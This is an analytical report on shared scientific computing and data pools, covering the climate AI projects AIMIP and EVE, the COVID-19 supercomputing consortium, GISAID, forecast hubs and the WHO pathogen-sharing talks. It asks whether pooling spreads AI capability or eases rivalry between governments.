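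In July 2023 Bjorn Stevens of the Max Planck Institute for Meteorology and other scientists met in Berlin to plan a version with several centres, called Earth Virtualization Engines (EVE). In a 2024 paper of the same name, Stevens and several dozen co-authors proposed an international federation of centres that would run kilometre-scale simulations and make the results easy for people everywhere to use. The signatories were mostly researchers, who could not commit their governments to pay. LUMI alone had a budget of around €200 million, and a federation would need several machines of that class.

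Destination Earth, which the EU started before the Berlin meeting and runs with European institutions, is the operating project most like EVE. It shows that governments will pay for much of the science in the EVE proposal, but not that they will fund a worldwide centre.

Finer cells also leave less computing time for other work. In the time one simulation takes at 1 kilometre, modellers could run 27 at 3 kilometres on the same computer. They need many runs to tell a warming trend from chance variation, and different models because each has its own errors. A federation could keep some of the variety of models that a single centre with one model might lose.

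AI climate models can use up to a thousand times less computing than conventional ones (Henn, 2026, *Introducing AIMIP*). This makes it less urgent to give every scientist access to a supercomputer, but developers still need simulations of a warmer world to train and check these models. A world climate centre might therefore be most useful as a supplier of free training data, much as ECMWF is with ERA5.

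For an arms race, the important difference between a world climate centre and ICAIN would be the centre's joint ownership. If the United States and China both paid for it, each would have something to lose by leaving. They would also have to agree on who could use its chips and for what, because advanced GPUs can also train other kinds of AI.

### Shared tests and shared plans

Scientists can also agree on a common test and run it on their own computers. Climate modellers have done this for decades through model intercomparison projects, in which every group runs the same experiment and publishes its output in the same format. AIMIP extends the method to AI. Ai2, a non-profit AI institute in Seattle, leads the project and published the first results in May 2026.

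Developers may train a model only on ERA5 data from 1979 to 2014. The model must then simulate the atmosphere from 1979 to 2024, including ten years outside its training data. The organisers supply the observed state of the ocean and sea ice, so the test covers only the atmosphere. Ai2 and five outside groups, including Google Research and NVIDIA, submitted eight simulations.

Most of the models reproduced the average climate better than a conventional model did, and the best of them halved the error in quantities such as air temperature near the ground. They were less reliable at simulating climate change. Some tracked the warming of recent decades well, while others underestimated it significantly. When the organisers suddenly warmed the simulated ocean surface by 2 or 4 degrees, the models' predictions diverged widely, and some looked physically implausible.

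No developer had to expose its weaknesses in this way, and a company's announcement might have reported only the average climate. AIMIP got this information without a joint budget or a new machine. The German Climate Computing Center hosts the data, and other scientists are already using them. Later phases, which might include the ocean and future emissions, depend on whether the first phase proves useful.

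The Trillion Parameter Consortium's ambitions are closer to frontier AI. Argonne National Laboratory, a US government laboratory near Chicago, announced it in November 2023 with universities, supercomputing centres and chip companies from the United States, Europe, Japan and elsewhere. They wanted to build very large AI models for science. A model with a trillion parameters would be about 27,000 times the size of GraphCast. The consortium has mostly organised working groups and conferences, including a conference in California in July 2025. Its members keep their own machines and budgets.

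The United States and the European Commission signed the Administrative Arrangement on Artificial Intelligence for the Public Good in January 2023. It covers extreme weather and climate forecasting, emergency response, health, electricity grids and agriculture. American data would stay in the United States and European data in Europe, but researchers would build models that could learn from both. This avoids the legal problems of moving sensitive records.

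By April 2024 the two sides had reported through their Trade and Technology Council that joint working groups had defined milestones for extreme weather, energy and emergency response. After fifteen months, they had a work plan but not yet a forecasting service. The council's ministers did not meet again that year or the next. Because the arrangement was between friendly governments, it could not have tested whether joint research eases tensions between rivals.

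### When a company pays

In November 2026 Google.org agreed to fund a model that a public climate pool might otherwise have built. Ai2 will receive about $5 million, plus $1.8 million in cloud computing credits, over three years (Bishop, 2026, *Ai2 gets $5M from Google to turn AI weather model*). The grant is worth around $2.3 million a year, not far below the £2.1 million a year that ECMWF's council set aside for AI.

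Ai2 will use the money to develop NeuralGCM+, based on Google's NeuralGCM. The existing model uses physical equations for large movements of air and a neural network for smaller processes such as cloud formation. In one public test, an atmosphere-only version simulated a year in eight minutes on a single Google chip. At that speed, a century would take about 13 hours.

Ai2 plans to add the ocean, which absorbs and redistributes heat, to its model. It aims for smaller regional errors than conventional models make when simulating the past 50 years. It will also test the model in warmer climates absent from the training data, where several AIMIP entries failed. Ai2 will use conventional simulations as the reference, so the project still relies on climate modelling done elsewhere.

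The model will be open source, with instructions that let outsiders train it, adapt it and contribute code. Ai2 will also make it run better on common GPUs, which matters to laboratories without Google's chips. Ai2 hopes many climate laboratories will eventually use and improve a shared platform.

Google.org supports such work more widely. *17 organizations using AI to accelerate scientific breakthroughs* (Johnson, 2026) announced $36 million for projects on climate and health, an average of about $2.1 million per organisation. A company can make grants like these without waiting for two dozen governments to agree. It can also choose not to renew them, and the scientists who rely on the results have no say in that decision.

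### Money, control and durability

| | Who pays | Who decides | Who keeps the results | What could end it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ICAIN | Partners donate computing | Owners control the machines; the network matches projects | Results are public; the Red Cross keeps its data | Partners stop donating |
| EVE, as proposed | Governments would have to | A federation of centres | Users everywhere would have access | Governments do not fund it |
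| Trillion Parameter Consortium | Each member | Each member, with joint working groups | Mostly the members | Members lose interest |
| AIMIP | Each modelling group | Organisers set the test | Simulations are public | Too few groups enter |
| US–EU arrangement | Each side's agencies | Joint working groups | Each side keeps its data | Either government loses interest |
| Google's grant to Ai2 | Google.org | Ai2, within the terms of the grant | Ai2 plans to release the model | The money runs out |

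Open results can outlast the organisation that produced them. If Google.org does not renew its grant in 2029, a laboratory in Nairobi will still be able to run any version of NeuralGCM+ that Ai2 has released. But the laboratory may have nobody to ask for help when the model needs correcting, and it will need its own staff and chips to improve the model. ECMWF's members have a stronger guarantee because no government can leave their treaty quickly.

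When research results are open to everyone, computing time is the only thing left to withhold from a country that is racing to build AI. The owners of the Alps and LUMI supercomputers could refuse it access, but that would matter most to countries with few machines of their own. The United States and China have plenty, so the threat would have little effect on either.

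## What the pandemic pools achieved and what happened to them

From early 2020, scientists responded to COVID-19 by lending each other supercomputers, sharing virus sequences and combining their forecasts, sometimes within days of first discussing the idea. Governments all faced the same virus, so they were unlikely to get a better reason to work with their rivals.

### A supercomputer pool built in a week

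In early March 2020 American agencies, universities and companies were each offering computers to coronavirus researchers, with little coordination. Darío Gil, the director of IBM Research, wanted a single pool and took the idea to Michael Kratsios, the US chief technology officer, on 17 March. The White House announced the COVID-19 High Performance Computing Consortium five days later, and the first project started on 26 March.

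*The Covid-19 High-Performance Computing Consortium* (Brase, Campbell and colleagues, 2022) is the organisers' own history. The consortium started quickly partly because its members signed no formal agreement with each other. They accepted a short statement of intent to lend machines and experts free of charge, at their own risk, and not to try to restrict one another. ECMWF's founders, by comparison, waited two years for enough governments to ratify their treaty.

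The pool started with about 300 petaflops of computing power (a petaflop is a million billion calculations a second). The COVID-19 HPC Consortium's paper *The COVID-19 High Performance Computing Consortium* reports that the pool eventually reached 603 petaflops and nearly 50,000 GPUs. When the pool stood at 483 petaflops, the US Department of Energy put the commercial cost of the machines at more than $1 billion.

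The COVID-19 HPC Consortium's *Who we are* lists members from six countries. The British figure below comes from UKRI's *How high performance computing's power helped fight COVID-19*, and the others come from the consortium.

| Country | Members | Computing offered (petaflops) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| United States | Federal agencies, national laboratories, universities, companies | Most of the total, including 200 from the Summit supercomputer |
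| Japan | Science ministry, RIKEN | About 89, from Fugaku |
| South Korea | KISTI | 25.7 |
| United Kingdom | UK Digital Research Infrastructure | 20 |
| Sweden | PDC | 2.5 |
| Switzerland | CSCS | Not stated |

Together, Japan, South Korea, Britain and Sweden offered about 137 petaflops, a little under a quarter of the total.

No Chinese institution was a member or one of the nine affiliates, which provided software and expertise. The partner initiatives were in Europe and Australia. Yet China had the world's third and fourth fastest supercomputers, according to the November 2019 TOP500 ranking. Brase and colleagues do not mention a Chinese application or a refusal, but they say that the White House science office vetted requests to join.

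The machines' users were a wider group. The White House invited researchers worldwide to apply, although it also called the project part of a "whole-of-America response". Thomas (2021) reported in *COVID-19 HPC Consortium reflects on past year* that the pool was serving scientists in 17 countries after a year. Some may have worked in China, but using the machines would not have given the Chinese government a stake in the pool.

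### From proposal to supercomputer

Researchers applied through a system that the National Science Foundation already used for nearly 2,000 requests a year. A panel of scientists judged each proposal on five points: the likely benefit against COVID-19, the soundness of the method, whether it needed a supercomputer, how much computing it needed, and the team's experience with supercomputers. A second panel, drawn from the members that supplied the computers, then matched the approved projects to machines. The owner of each machine still had to give the researchers access, which typically took a day or two.

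The consortium reviewed more than 200 proposals and supported over 115 projects. By the end of 2021 these had produced more than 70 publications, datasets and other results. A team at the University of Tennessee used Summit and Google's cloud to search for drugs. Laboratory tests then showed that three already approved compounds could inhibit the live virus, and two of them entered clinical trials. Researchers at Duke University simulated the air flow when two patients share a ventilator, and used the results to apply for emergency authorisation from the US drug regulator. A San Diego team forecast hospital demand for each county in California, and the state published its model.

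Brase and colleagues nevertheless call the direct effect on the pandemic "mixed". Projects on the biology of the virus did well, but those closest to patients did less well. The organisers suggest that medical teams had less experience with supercomputers, could not easily get patient data and had weak links to hospitals. The fifth criterion may have made this worse by favouring people who already knew how to use the machines. The organisers also regretted not involving the main American health agencies earlier.

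The lack of contracts also caused problems. Without rules on intellectual property, the consortium could support only work that researchers would publish, which shut out much of the drug industry. It had no common accounts for computer time either, so the organisers could not measure how much of the pool people used.

Epidemic modellers had similar trouble. Chard and Ozik (2023) report in *Developing Distributed High-performance Computing Capabilities of an Open Science Platform* that the pandemic exposed gaps in access to large computers, moving software between them, sharing data and reproducing results. They built a prototype platform to coordinate epidemic modelling across several machines.

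The consortium stopped accepting requests on 1 May 2022. Its organisers wanted a permanent successor, and the US government published a plan for one, *National Strategic Computing Reserve* (Parashar, Friedlander and colleagues, 2021). The writing team included an official from the Department of Defense. The reserve would serve one country. Brase and colleagues compare it to the merchant marine, which the government can call on in wartime, and describe advanced computing as a "strategic national asset".

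### Cooperation against the virus, competition with China

In May 2020 the G7 science ministers met to discuss the pandemic. The White House announced that the consortium would share data and resources with PRACE, Europe's supercomputing partnership, and that the British and Swiss members were joining. At the same meeting, the ministers launched the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence, which would work on the coronavirus first.

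The United States had originally declined to join that partnership. It later joined to contrast its approach to AI with China's, according to FedScoop's *The US joined a global AI partnership for coronavirus recovery*. Kratsios, who had helped create the computing pool two months earlier, wrote in the *Wall Street Journal* that authoritarian governments were twisting AI to violate rights. He accused the Chinese Communist Party of using it to punish critics of its pandemic response.

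The computing pool had a medical purpose, and its organisers do not describe it as a move against China. But the American government readily treated joint AI research on a disease as part of its competition with China. Anyone who argues that such research calms rivals has to explain why the same official promoted both in the same week.

### GISAID, a database with conditions

Chinese and American laboratories shared virus sequences through a pool called GISAID. It opened in 2008, after a dispute over bird flu samples. Indonesia had stopped sending them to the World Health Organization's laboratories because foreign companies could use them to make vaccines that Indonesians could not afford.

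Older databases such as GenBank let anyone download sequences anonymously and use them without conditions. Scientists in poorer countries feared that better-equipped laboratories would publish discoveries from their data first. GISAID's access agreement offers them some protection. Users must identify themselves, credit the laboratories that supplied the data and try to collaborate with them. Users may not share the data with anyone who has not accepted the same terms. GISAID says in *Data-related complaints, 28 September 2025* (2025) that it gives "only verifiable, rather than anonymous access" to protect the contributors' rights.

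GISAID had 14.4 million coronavirus sequences by January 2023, according to EncycloReader, a copy of Wikipedia. The database also sped up the response to new variants. When South African scientists uploaded Omicron sequences in November 2021, they learned that Botswana and Hong Kong had found the variant too. Within days, many governments banned flights from southern Africa, which penalized countries that had shared their data.

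Chinese scientists shared early genomes of the COVID-19 virus through GISAID in January 2020. Three years later, researchers at China's disease control agency uploaded raw sequences from the Wuhan market where many of the first known patients had worked or shopped. Florence Débarre, a French evolutionary biologist, noticed the sequences and analysed them with colleagues abroad. GISAID then withdrew the files from view at the Chinese researchers' request. When the foreign group published a report, GISAID accused the group of breaking the access rules and suspended its members' access. GISAID restored it a day later as a "show of goodwill", according to Science Chronicle's *GISAID temporarily lifts ban on authors of Zenodo report* (2025).

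Cautious laboratories use GISAID partly because it gives contributors control over their data. That control kept a rival in the pool, but it also let the Chinese researchers withdraw the data that mattered most for trust when the origin of the virus had become a political dispute.

In April 2023 *Science* reported that GISAID had cut off researchers who criticised it. The journal also raised questions about GISAID's founder, Peter Bogner. GISAID denied retaliating and promised to improve its governance, according to the South China Morning Post's *Global virus database GISAID pledges clarity on operations*.

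A larger dispute began in 2025, when Nextstrain, an open project that maps how viruses evolve, lost the regularly updated data files on which its global coronavirus analyses depended. GISAID offered to run Nextstrain's software itself and hand over the results. According to Nextstrain's *Interruption to GISAID-based SARS-CoV-2 sequence analyses* (2025), the project refused because its developers change their methods constantly and wanted to keep their own analyses clearly separate from other people's.

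GISAID says that Nextstrain broke the rules by releasing information about the sequences on a public site and letting visitors download some of the sequences. Nextstrain's *GISAID fact check* (2025) calls much of this a misrepresentation. According to GISAID's *Facts surrounding data-related complaints, 20 January 2026* (2026), audits found that several users had violated their agreements, and GISAID ended their feeds. In *Individual One redacted correspondence* (2026), GISAID terminated by email an agreement dating from 17 March 2020. In *Individual Four redacted correspondence* (2026), GISAID accused the recipient of republishing data from a feed it had approved for one software package.

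Nextstrain and members of three other projects that track the virus accused GISAID of a "re-writing of history" in their *Joint response to GISAID regarding termination of SARS-CoV-2 data feeds* (2026). An outsider cannot easily judge who broke which terms, but the dispute shows how much depends on the organisation that interprets them. ECMWF's council can expel a country only by a unanimous vote of the other members, whereas GISAID can end a feed by email.

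The database is still in use, though countries now sequence far fewer samples. *COVID-19 Genomic Sequencing analysis* (Honey, 2026) counted 19,109 coronavirus genomes in it for 1 July to 25 October 2026. That is about 160 a day, compared with an average of roughly 13,000 a day up to January 2023. The recent figure will rise somewhat as laboratories upload late samples.

### Forecast hubs

Teams share much less in a forecast hub. Each team keeps its data, software and computers to itself and submits only its predictions, in a common format. Researchers at the University of Massachusetts Amherst started the American hub with the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in April 2020. A European hub followed in March 2021.

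Every week, each team submitted a range of possible outcomes, such as the number of deaths that it thought had a 90 per cent chance of not being exceeded. The hub combined the corresponding numbers from all the teams, in later versions by taking the median. If three teams' central forecasts for next week are 800, 1,000 and 2,200 deaths, the mean is 1,333 but the median is 1,000, because one extreme forecast affects the median less.

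To compare accuracy, the hubs used a score that rewards narrow ranges and penalises ranges that miss. If a team gives a range from l to u and a probability 1 − α that the true number will fall inside it, the score is

(u − l) + (2/α) × (distance by which the true number falls outside the range)

and lower is better. An 80 per cent range from 800 to 1,200 scores 400 if 1,000 people die. If 1,300 die, the miss of 100 is multiplied by 10 and the score rises to 1,400. The full score averages this over several ranges and adds a term for the central forecast.

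*Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality in the United States* (Cramer, Ray and colleagues, 2022) assessed the American hub, to which more than 90 groups had contributed. Of the 27 individual models that submitted regularly enough to compare, about a third did no better than a naive baseline. The combined forecast was the most consistently accurate for deaths at state and national level. *Predictive performance of multi-model ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 across European nations* (Sherratt, Gruson and colleagues, 2023) reported much the same for 32 countries. The European combination beat 91 per cent of the individual models' forecasts of deaths and 83 per cent of their forecasts of cases, though its case forecasts became less reliable further ahead.

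Combining forecasts works because different teams make different mistakes and nobody knows which model will be best next month. But two models built for California beat the state's combined forecast of hospital patients at county level, according to *Fostering public health and academic partnerships*. Their developers worked closely with the state health department and had access to more detailed data than the public did.

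The hubs have lasted better than the computing pool. The CDC launched its own COVID-19 hub in 2024, and the EU's disease agency developed RespiCast, which covers several respiratory illnesses. The hubs are cheap to run, and public health agencies want the forecasts every winter. But a team gives up almost nothing by taking part, so its participation would do little to reassure a rival government.

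### Berlin, and an unfinished bargain

The World Health Organization (WHO) opened its Hub for Pandemic and Epidemic Intelligence in Berlin in September 2021, with an initial $100 million from Germany. The hub develops tools for detecting outbreaks, including EIOS, which scans news reports and other public sources for early signs of disease, increasingly with the help of AI. Scanning public sources does not require a government's permission, so EIOS can detect an outbreak that officials would prefer to hide. But news reports do not contain virus genomes or hospital records, and for those the WHO still depends on its members, which have not included the United States since January 2026.

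The Pandemic Agreement was supposed to make the sharing of viruses more reliable. According to the WHO, the World Health Assembly adopted it as a legally binding treaty on 20 May 2025. Governments had not yet agreed on its central bargain, the Pathogen Access and Benefit-Sharing (PABS) system, so they left that for an annex. Countries cannot sign the treaty until the annex is finished.

Under PABS, countries would quickly share samples and sequences of dangerous pathogens. In return, participating manufacturers would reserve some of the resulting vaccines, drugs and tests for the WHO. The treaty's target is 20 per cent of production during a pandemic, at least half of it donated.

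Governments missed their first deadline, in May 2026. In July they agreed that they needed more talks (WHO, 2026). At the next round, in September, almost all the regional groups that spoke at the opening called for contracts with drug companies (Cullinan, 2026, *Developing Countries Unite Over Need For Binding Contracts With Pharma*). Américo Zampetti, the EU's negotiator, had just warned that ideological polarisation over access to pathogens could wreck the agreement (Cullinan, 2026, *As Pandemic Talks Resume, EU Diplomat Sharply Criticises ‘Ideological Polarisation’*).

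Much of the disagreement resembles the one over GISAID. Patnaik (2026), in *Sovereign Control Over Pathogen Information*, sees control over such information as the central issue in the system's design. A country that cannot trace who uses its sequences will struggle to claim a share of the products. But many scientists want tools like Nextstrain to have automatic access. Think Global Health's *To Finish the Pandemic Agreement, WHO Needs a Trustworthy Viral Database* proposes open but traceable access and suggests building on the software behind Pathoplexus, a newer alternative to GISAID.

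In September the negotiators were still discussing which pathogens the system should cover and which laboratories and databases should take part, but Ramakrishnan's *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (2026) reports a mostly calm atmosphere and some convergence. After two more weeks of talks in November, the Brazilian ambassador Tovar da Silva Nunes described considerable progress on both access and benefits, according to News.at's *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen* (2026). Governments now hope to adopt the annex in May 2027, according to the WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026).

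PABS is a real attempt at a conditional pool, with access given in exchange for vaccine doses and money. Governments have found even that hard to agree on so soon after a pandemic, and a bargain over frontier AI would require far more from the leading countries.

The UN General Assembly planned to adopt a non-binding declaration on pandemics by consensus on 25 September 2026. The United States objected, partly because the text referred to the unfinished PABS talks. The EU had separate complaints and insisted that companies should transfer technology only voluntarily, according to CIDRAP's *US, EU object to UN declaration on future pandemics*. The Assembly adopted the declaration on 12 October by 153 votes to 3, as reported in allAfrica's *General Assembly Adopts Pandemic Declaration, but Not By Consensus* (2026). The United States, Israel and Argentina voted against.

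### Did the rivals compete less?

Sharing computers did not stop friendly governments from competing for vaccines. The American consortium's partners included two Australian supercomputing centres and PRACE, of which Italy was a leading member. In March 2021 Italy blocked a shipment of about 250,000 AstraZeneca doses to Australia because the EU was short of them. The draft UN declaration, *PPPR Political Declaration Final Text for Silence Procedure* (2026), acknowledges that inequities "hindered timely and equitable access" to COVID-19 products.

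The vaccine rivalry between the United States and China was harsher. Reuters reported in 2024 that the American military had begun a secret social media campaign in the Philippines in 2020 to discredit the Chinese vaccine Sinovac. Scientists in both countries were contributing to GISAID at the time.

The Department of Energy praised the technology companies in the computing pool, whose founding members included Microsoft and Google, for working together although they were "normally competitors". In February 2023, nine months after the pool closed to new requests, Microsoft added an AI chatbot to its search engine to compete with Google's. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told *The Verge* that he wanted people to know "we made them dance", referring to Google.

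Two years of lending computers may have been too little time to change anyone's habits. That explanation applies less well to GISAID, which had been running for over a decade when the pandemic began. The American computing pool also provides no evidence on whether joint work would have reassured China, because China was not in it.

The pool's two founders later took important jobs in American AI policy. In July 2025 Kratsios, by then the president's science adviser, co-signed a national AI plan titled *Winning the Race*. Gil became the energy department's undersecretary for science and took charge of the Genesis Mission, a programme to speed up research with AI, which the White House compared to the Manhattan Project. The South China Morning Post reported that a separate American programme to export AI excludes partners from "countries of concern", including China. Both men knew from experience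 how quickly institutions can pool their computers, and by 2025 they were using that knowledge to build up America's lead.

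## Whether open data and shared computing change where AI is built

Pooling data and computing may change who can build AI, even if it does nothing to calm rival governments. Economists have measured how cheaper data and extra computer time affect research, but they counted published papers, not AI models. Weather forecasting is a more direct case, because developers on three continents have trained models on the same free European dataset.

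### When satellite images became cheaper

NASA's Landsat satellites have photographed the Earth since 1972. In 1985 the US government handed the programme and all its images to a private operator, which charged $4,400 per image and prohibited buyers from sharing them. In 1995 the government took the programme back, cut the price to $2,500 and let scientists share images for free. A typical study of environmental change needs at least six images, so its minimum data cost fell from $26,400 to $15,000, or to nothing if a colleague already had the images.

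Nagaraj, Shears and de Vaan (2020), in *Improving data access democratizes and diversifies science*, treated the 1995 drop in Landsat image prices as a natural experiment. They collected about 24,000 publications by more than 34,000 authors and matched them to the almost 3,000 places studied. Landsat papers became much more common after 1995, but the growth of science as a whole and the spread of the web could also explain the increase. To isolate the effect of access, they needed a comparison with places where cheaper images made less difference.

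Clouds and technical faults had created such places. Landsat divides the land into blocks about 115 miles across, and by 1985 some blocks had many clear images while others had few. A price cut matters less where there is little to buy. Nagaraj and colleagues compared the better-covered half of the blocks with the other half, before and after 1995. In outline, the effect is

(high after − high before) − (low after − low before)

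where "high" and "low" are the average numbers of papers per block per year in the two halves. The subtraction removes permanent differences between blocks, and anything that affected all blocks equally.

They estimate that better access tripled the number of papers about the well-covered blocks, relative to the others. The number of highly cited papers rose sixfold, and the chance that anyone published on a given block in a given year rose by about half. The base was low, averaging 0.15 papers per block per year, with about one highly cited paper for every 500 blocks. The result held when they left out China, where research was expanding quickly, and when they compared Landsat papers with more than 50,000 other papers in earth and environmental science.

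Most of the growth came from authors outside the high-income countries and outside the world's top 50 universities. Researchers in parts of South America, Africa, Eastern Europe, the Middle East and China began to publish with Landsat. Newcomers introduced 3,982 new study locations, compared with 1,965 from authors who had used the images before 1995. One Chinese team used Landsat to study a disease that freshwater snails spread in Sichuan. Nagaraj and colleagues are more cautious about this geographical shift than about the total number of papers, and call their estimates of it descriptive, not causal.

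Free data helped the Landsat newcomers because images had been a large part of their costs. Someone with six images and an ordinary computer could write a paper. But a developer who downloads ERA5 still needs GPUs, and engineers who know how to use many of them at once. Learning to use satellite images also didn't teach the newcomers how to build a satellite.

Free data can still be too difficult to use. *Experts and end users discuss best practices and obstacles* reports on a workshop about cheap air-pollution sensors, where most participants said they lacked the technical knowledge or computing capacity to combine their readings with satellite data. Scientists in wealthy countries do most of the research that combines the two, including research on pollution in poorer countries.

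### More computer time

The effect of supercomputers on research is harder to measure, because promising projects tend to get more computer time. Boudou and McKeon (2024), in *Innovation Under Resource Constraints*, avoided this problem by using the records of XSEDE, a $257 million American programme that shared supercomputers among researchers until 2022. A committee first judged how much computer time each project needed, without knowing how much was available. Administrators then used a formula to cut the awards to fit the supply. Two projects with the same needs could therefore receive different amounts of time because one had applied in a busier quarter.

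Across 711 projects, researchers who received 10 percentage points more of the time they needed published about 15 per cent more papers. They also took on newer and less popular topics. Their papers had fewer citations but appeared in journals of similar quality.

The average project in this sample received 90 per cent of what it needed, so Boudou and McKeon mostly measured the effect of a little more computing on people who already had a lot. They also had to leave out projects for which they could find no papers. Their result is therefore weak evidence about whether a shared machine can get a new team started. XSEDE also did not spread computing between countries, since only researchers at American organisations could apply.

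The better evidence on first access comes from an earlier era of computing. Aldighieri and Malpassi (2026), in *Technological Breakthroughs and the Progress of Science*, traced the arrival of the first digital computers at 184 American universities between 1950 and 1970. Similar universities often got them years apart. New York University acquired a UNIVAC I in 1952 through a joint venture with the Atomic Energy Commission, while the University of Chicago did not get one until 1958, when the manufacturer donated it.

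Aldighieri and Malpassi compared academic subjects that had relied on manual calculation before 1945 with subjects that had not, at universities with and without a computer. In the physical sciences, the output of the calculation-heavy subjects grew about 15 per cent more over ten years. In a separate estimate for the physical and social sciences, publications rose by about 31 per cent in very calculation-heavy subjects and 17 per cent in those that calculated little.

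They conclude that computers helped most where scientists already knew what to calculate and lacked only the means to calculate it. Their clearest example is weather forecasting. In 1922, Lewis Fry Richardson described how to forecast the weather by calculation, but nobody could do the arithmetic fast enough until Jule Charney and colleagues used a digital computer in 1950.

A weather service with a good data archive and trained staff but no GPUs is in much the same position as meteorologists in the 1940s, and would probably gain a lot from a shared computer. A service without the archive or the staff would gain less.

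There is little evidence on AI research itself. Apon and Ngo (2014), in *Assessing the Effect of High Performance Computing Capabilities*, found that supercomputers on campus made universities more efficient at producing research in chemistry and physics but not in computer science, the subject closest to AI. They published before AI research depended on large machines, so the result may no longer hold. Wang, Quang Huynh and Tang (2026), in *Powering Innovation*, found that universities with access to high-performance computing became significantly more efficient at innovation. Neither measure of efficiency shows whether a university could train a competitive AI model.

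### Who built models with ERA5

The United States made Landsat images free in 2008, and Europe adopted the same policy for its Copernicus satellites, according to *Current and near-term advances in Earth observation for ecological applications*. Copernicus also funds ERA5.

*The Rise of AI in Weather and Climate Information* (Mozaffari, Duarte and colleagues, 2026) lists 12 leading AI weather and climate models. All 12 were trained at least partly on ERA5.

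| Main developer | Models |
| --- | --- |
| Google and Google DeepMind | GraphCast, GenCast, NeuralGCM |
| Microsoft | Aurora, ClimaX |
| NVIDIA | FourCastNet |
| Huawei | Pangu-Weather |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | FengWu |
| Fudan University and the China Meteorological Administration | FuXi |
| ECMWF | AIFS, AIFS-CRPS |
| University of Cambridge and partners | Aardvark Weather |

American companies led six of the models, if Google's London-based laboratory DeepMind counts as American. Chinese and European institutions led three each. ECMWF also helped build NeuralGCM and Aardvark Weather.

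ERA5 helped capability spread, but mainly to organisations that were already strong in AI. Physics-based forecasting needed so much computing that private companies could rarely do it, so national weather services dominated the field. For *Regimes of Scale in AI Meteorology*, Martin and Lin (2026) interviewed 18 forecasters and meteorologists about the AI models that followed. From 2022, NVIDIA, Huawei and Google DeepMind produced a series of these models, and many of their teams did not include a meteorologist. The companies had chips and engineers but no weather archive of their own, so they used ERA5, which Europe provided for free.

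The shared data also seem to have made the models more alike. Lang and colleagues found that AIFS's forecasts differed much less from GraphCast's than from those of ECMWF's physics model. They note that this is expected of two models trained on the same data in similar ways. A late starter with enough chips can therefore come close to the leaders.

Nobody can say how much of this ERA5 caused. Everyone got access at once, while chips and AI methods were also improving, so unlike with Landsat, there is no group without access to compare. NASA and the Japanese weather agency also produce reanalyses, and Google and Huawei would probably have built weather models from those without ERA5, though perhaps less accurate ones. Gupta, Sheshadri and Suri (2025), in *MAUSAM*, attribute ERA5's popularity to its fine detail and many decades of coverage.

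No institution in Africa, Latin America or South Asia led any of the 12 models. A lack of supercomputers is only part of the reason. Mozaffari and colleagues also list 22 selected computing systems and centres for weather and climate work. None is in Africa or South America, but some are in India, Japan, South Korea, Canada and Australia, and no institution in those countries led a model either. Some of the machines may have few GPUs, and these countries' weather services may have had fewer AI engineers than Google or Huawei.

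The table leaves out smaller models such as Norway's Bris and Germany's AICON, which suggest that spreading capability further takes more than free data. Both countries' weather services had ECMWF's free software as well as its data, and Norway had time on a shared supercomputer. Even ECMWF borrowed machines for the AIFS. Moldovan and colleagues thank European programmes for access to MareNostrum 5 in Barcelona as well as Leonardo. Free data was enough for Google, but public weather services also needed software and computer time, and the ones that got both were in rich countries.

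Companies use public machines as well. NVIDIA, which sells most of the chips these models run on, did one stage of FourCastNet 3's training on Perlmutter, a US government supercomputer in California. Scientists at the laboratory that runs Perlmutter helped develop the model.

Open data may matter less in future. Martin and Lin describe developers who are starting to buy observations from private suppliers instead of using state agencies' datasets. If the best training data become private, a newcomer with only ERA5 could no longer expect to match the leaders.

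### Who gets the better forecasts

A country can benefit from AI forecasts without building a model, but the benefits are uneven. Mozaffari and colleagues cite a 2023 finding by Linsenmeier and Shrader that temperature forecasts made seven days ahead in rich countries were more accurate than those made one day ahead in poor countries. AI has not closed this gap. In 2025, Olivetti and Messori found that the AIFS was better overall than ECMWF's physics model, but that wealthier and more densely populated regions gained more.

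Part of the explanation is that AI models learn errors from ERA5, which is less reliable where there are few weather stations and balloons. For example, ERA5 uses fixed maps of land use, so it misses some of the effects of deforestation in the Amazon. It also has systematic temperature errors in the Ethiopian highlands.

Mozaffari and colleagues offer a second, less convincing explanation. They argue that training reduces the global average error, and that regions with dense data dominate this average. But ERA5 has no gaps, so poor regions have as much training data as others, although it is less accurate. The AIFS, like GraphCast, also weights errors by area.

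Gupta and colleagues show how this can mislead developers. They tested seven AI models' temperature and wind forecasts over India and found errors 15 to 45 per cent larger when measured against 458 weather stations than against ERA5. A developer who tests only against ERA5 will therefore think the forecasts are better than they are. As in the Kenyan test of GraphCast, part of the difference may come from comparing a whole grid cell with a single station. Gupta and colleagues did not run the same test in Europe, so their result alone cannot show that India gets worse forecasts than Europe.

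Rich regions do not gain more on every measure. Lang and colleagues found that the AIFS generally predicted rain better than the physics model in the tropics, but did worse at short range outside them. For a farmer in Kenya, rain forecasts may matter more than temperature forecasts.

Weather services can also correct some of these errors by fine-tuning published models on local data, as Maina proposed after the ICAIN pilot in Kenya.

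### How much computing a weather model takes

To compare weather models with frontier AI, it helps to convert chips and days into a single quantity, the number of arithmetic operations in training:

operations = chips × hours × 3,600 × peak speed × utilisation

NVIDIA rates its V100 chip at a peak of 125 trillion operations a second in the low-precision arithmetic common in AI, the A100 at 312 trillion and the H100 at 989 trillion. The figures below assume that a training run achieves one third of a chip's peak speed, a share known as utilisation.

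Bonev, Kurth and colleagues (2025), in *FourCastNet 3*, trained their model in three stages:

1. 1,024 H100s ran for 78 hours, which is 79,872 chip-hours.
2. 512 A100s ran for 15 hours, which is 7,680 chip-hours.
3. 256 H100s ran for 8 hours, which is 2,048 chip-hours.

The total is 81,920 H100-hours and 7,680 A100-hours. Mozaffari and colleagues list H100s for the second stage too, which would make the total 89,600 H100-hours. At a utilisation of one third, the three stages come to about 10²³ operations. The same method gives the other figures in this table.

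| Model | Chips and time | Chip-hours | Operations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AIFS, 2024 version | 64 A100s for a week | 10,752 | 4 × 10²¹ |
| Aurora | 32 A100s for two and a half weeks | 13,440 | 5 × 10²¹ |
| Pangu-Weather, per model | 192 V100s for 16 days | 73,728 | 1 × 10²² |
| AIFS-CRPS | 64 H100s for 4 days and 128 for 7 days | 27,648 | 3 × 10²² |
| FourCastNet 3 | Three stages, as above | 89,600 | 1 × 10²³ |

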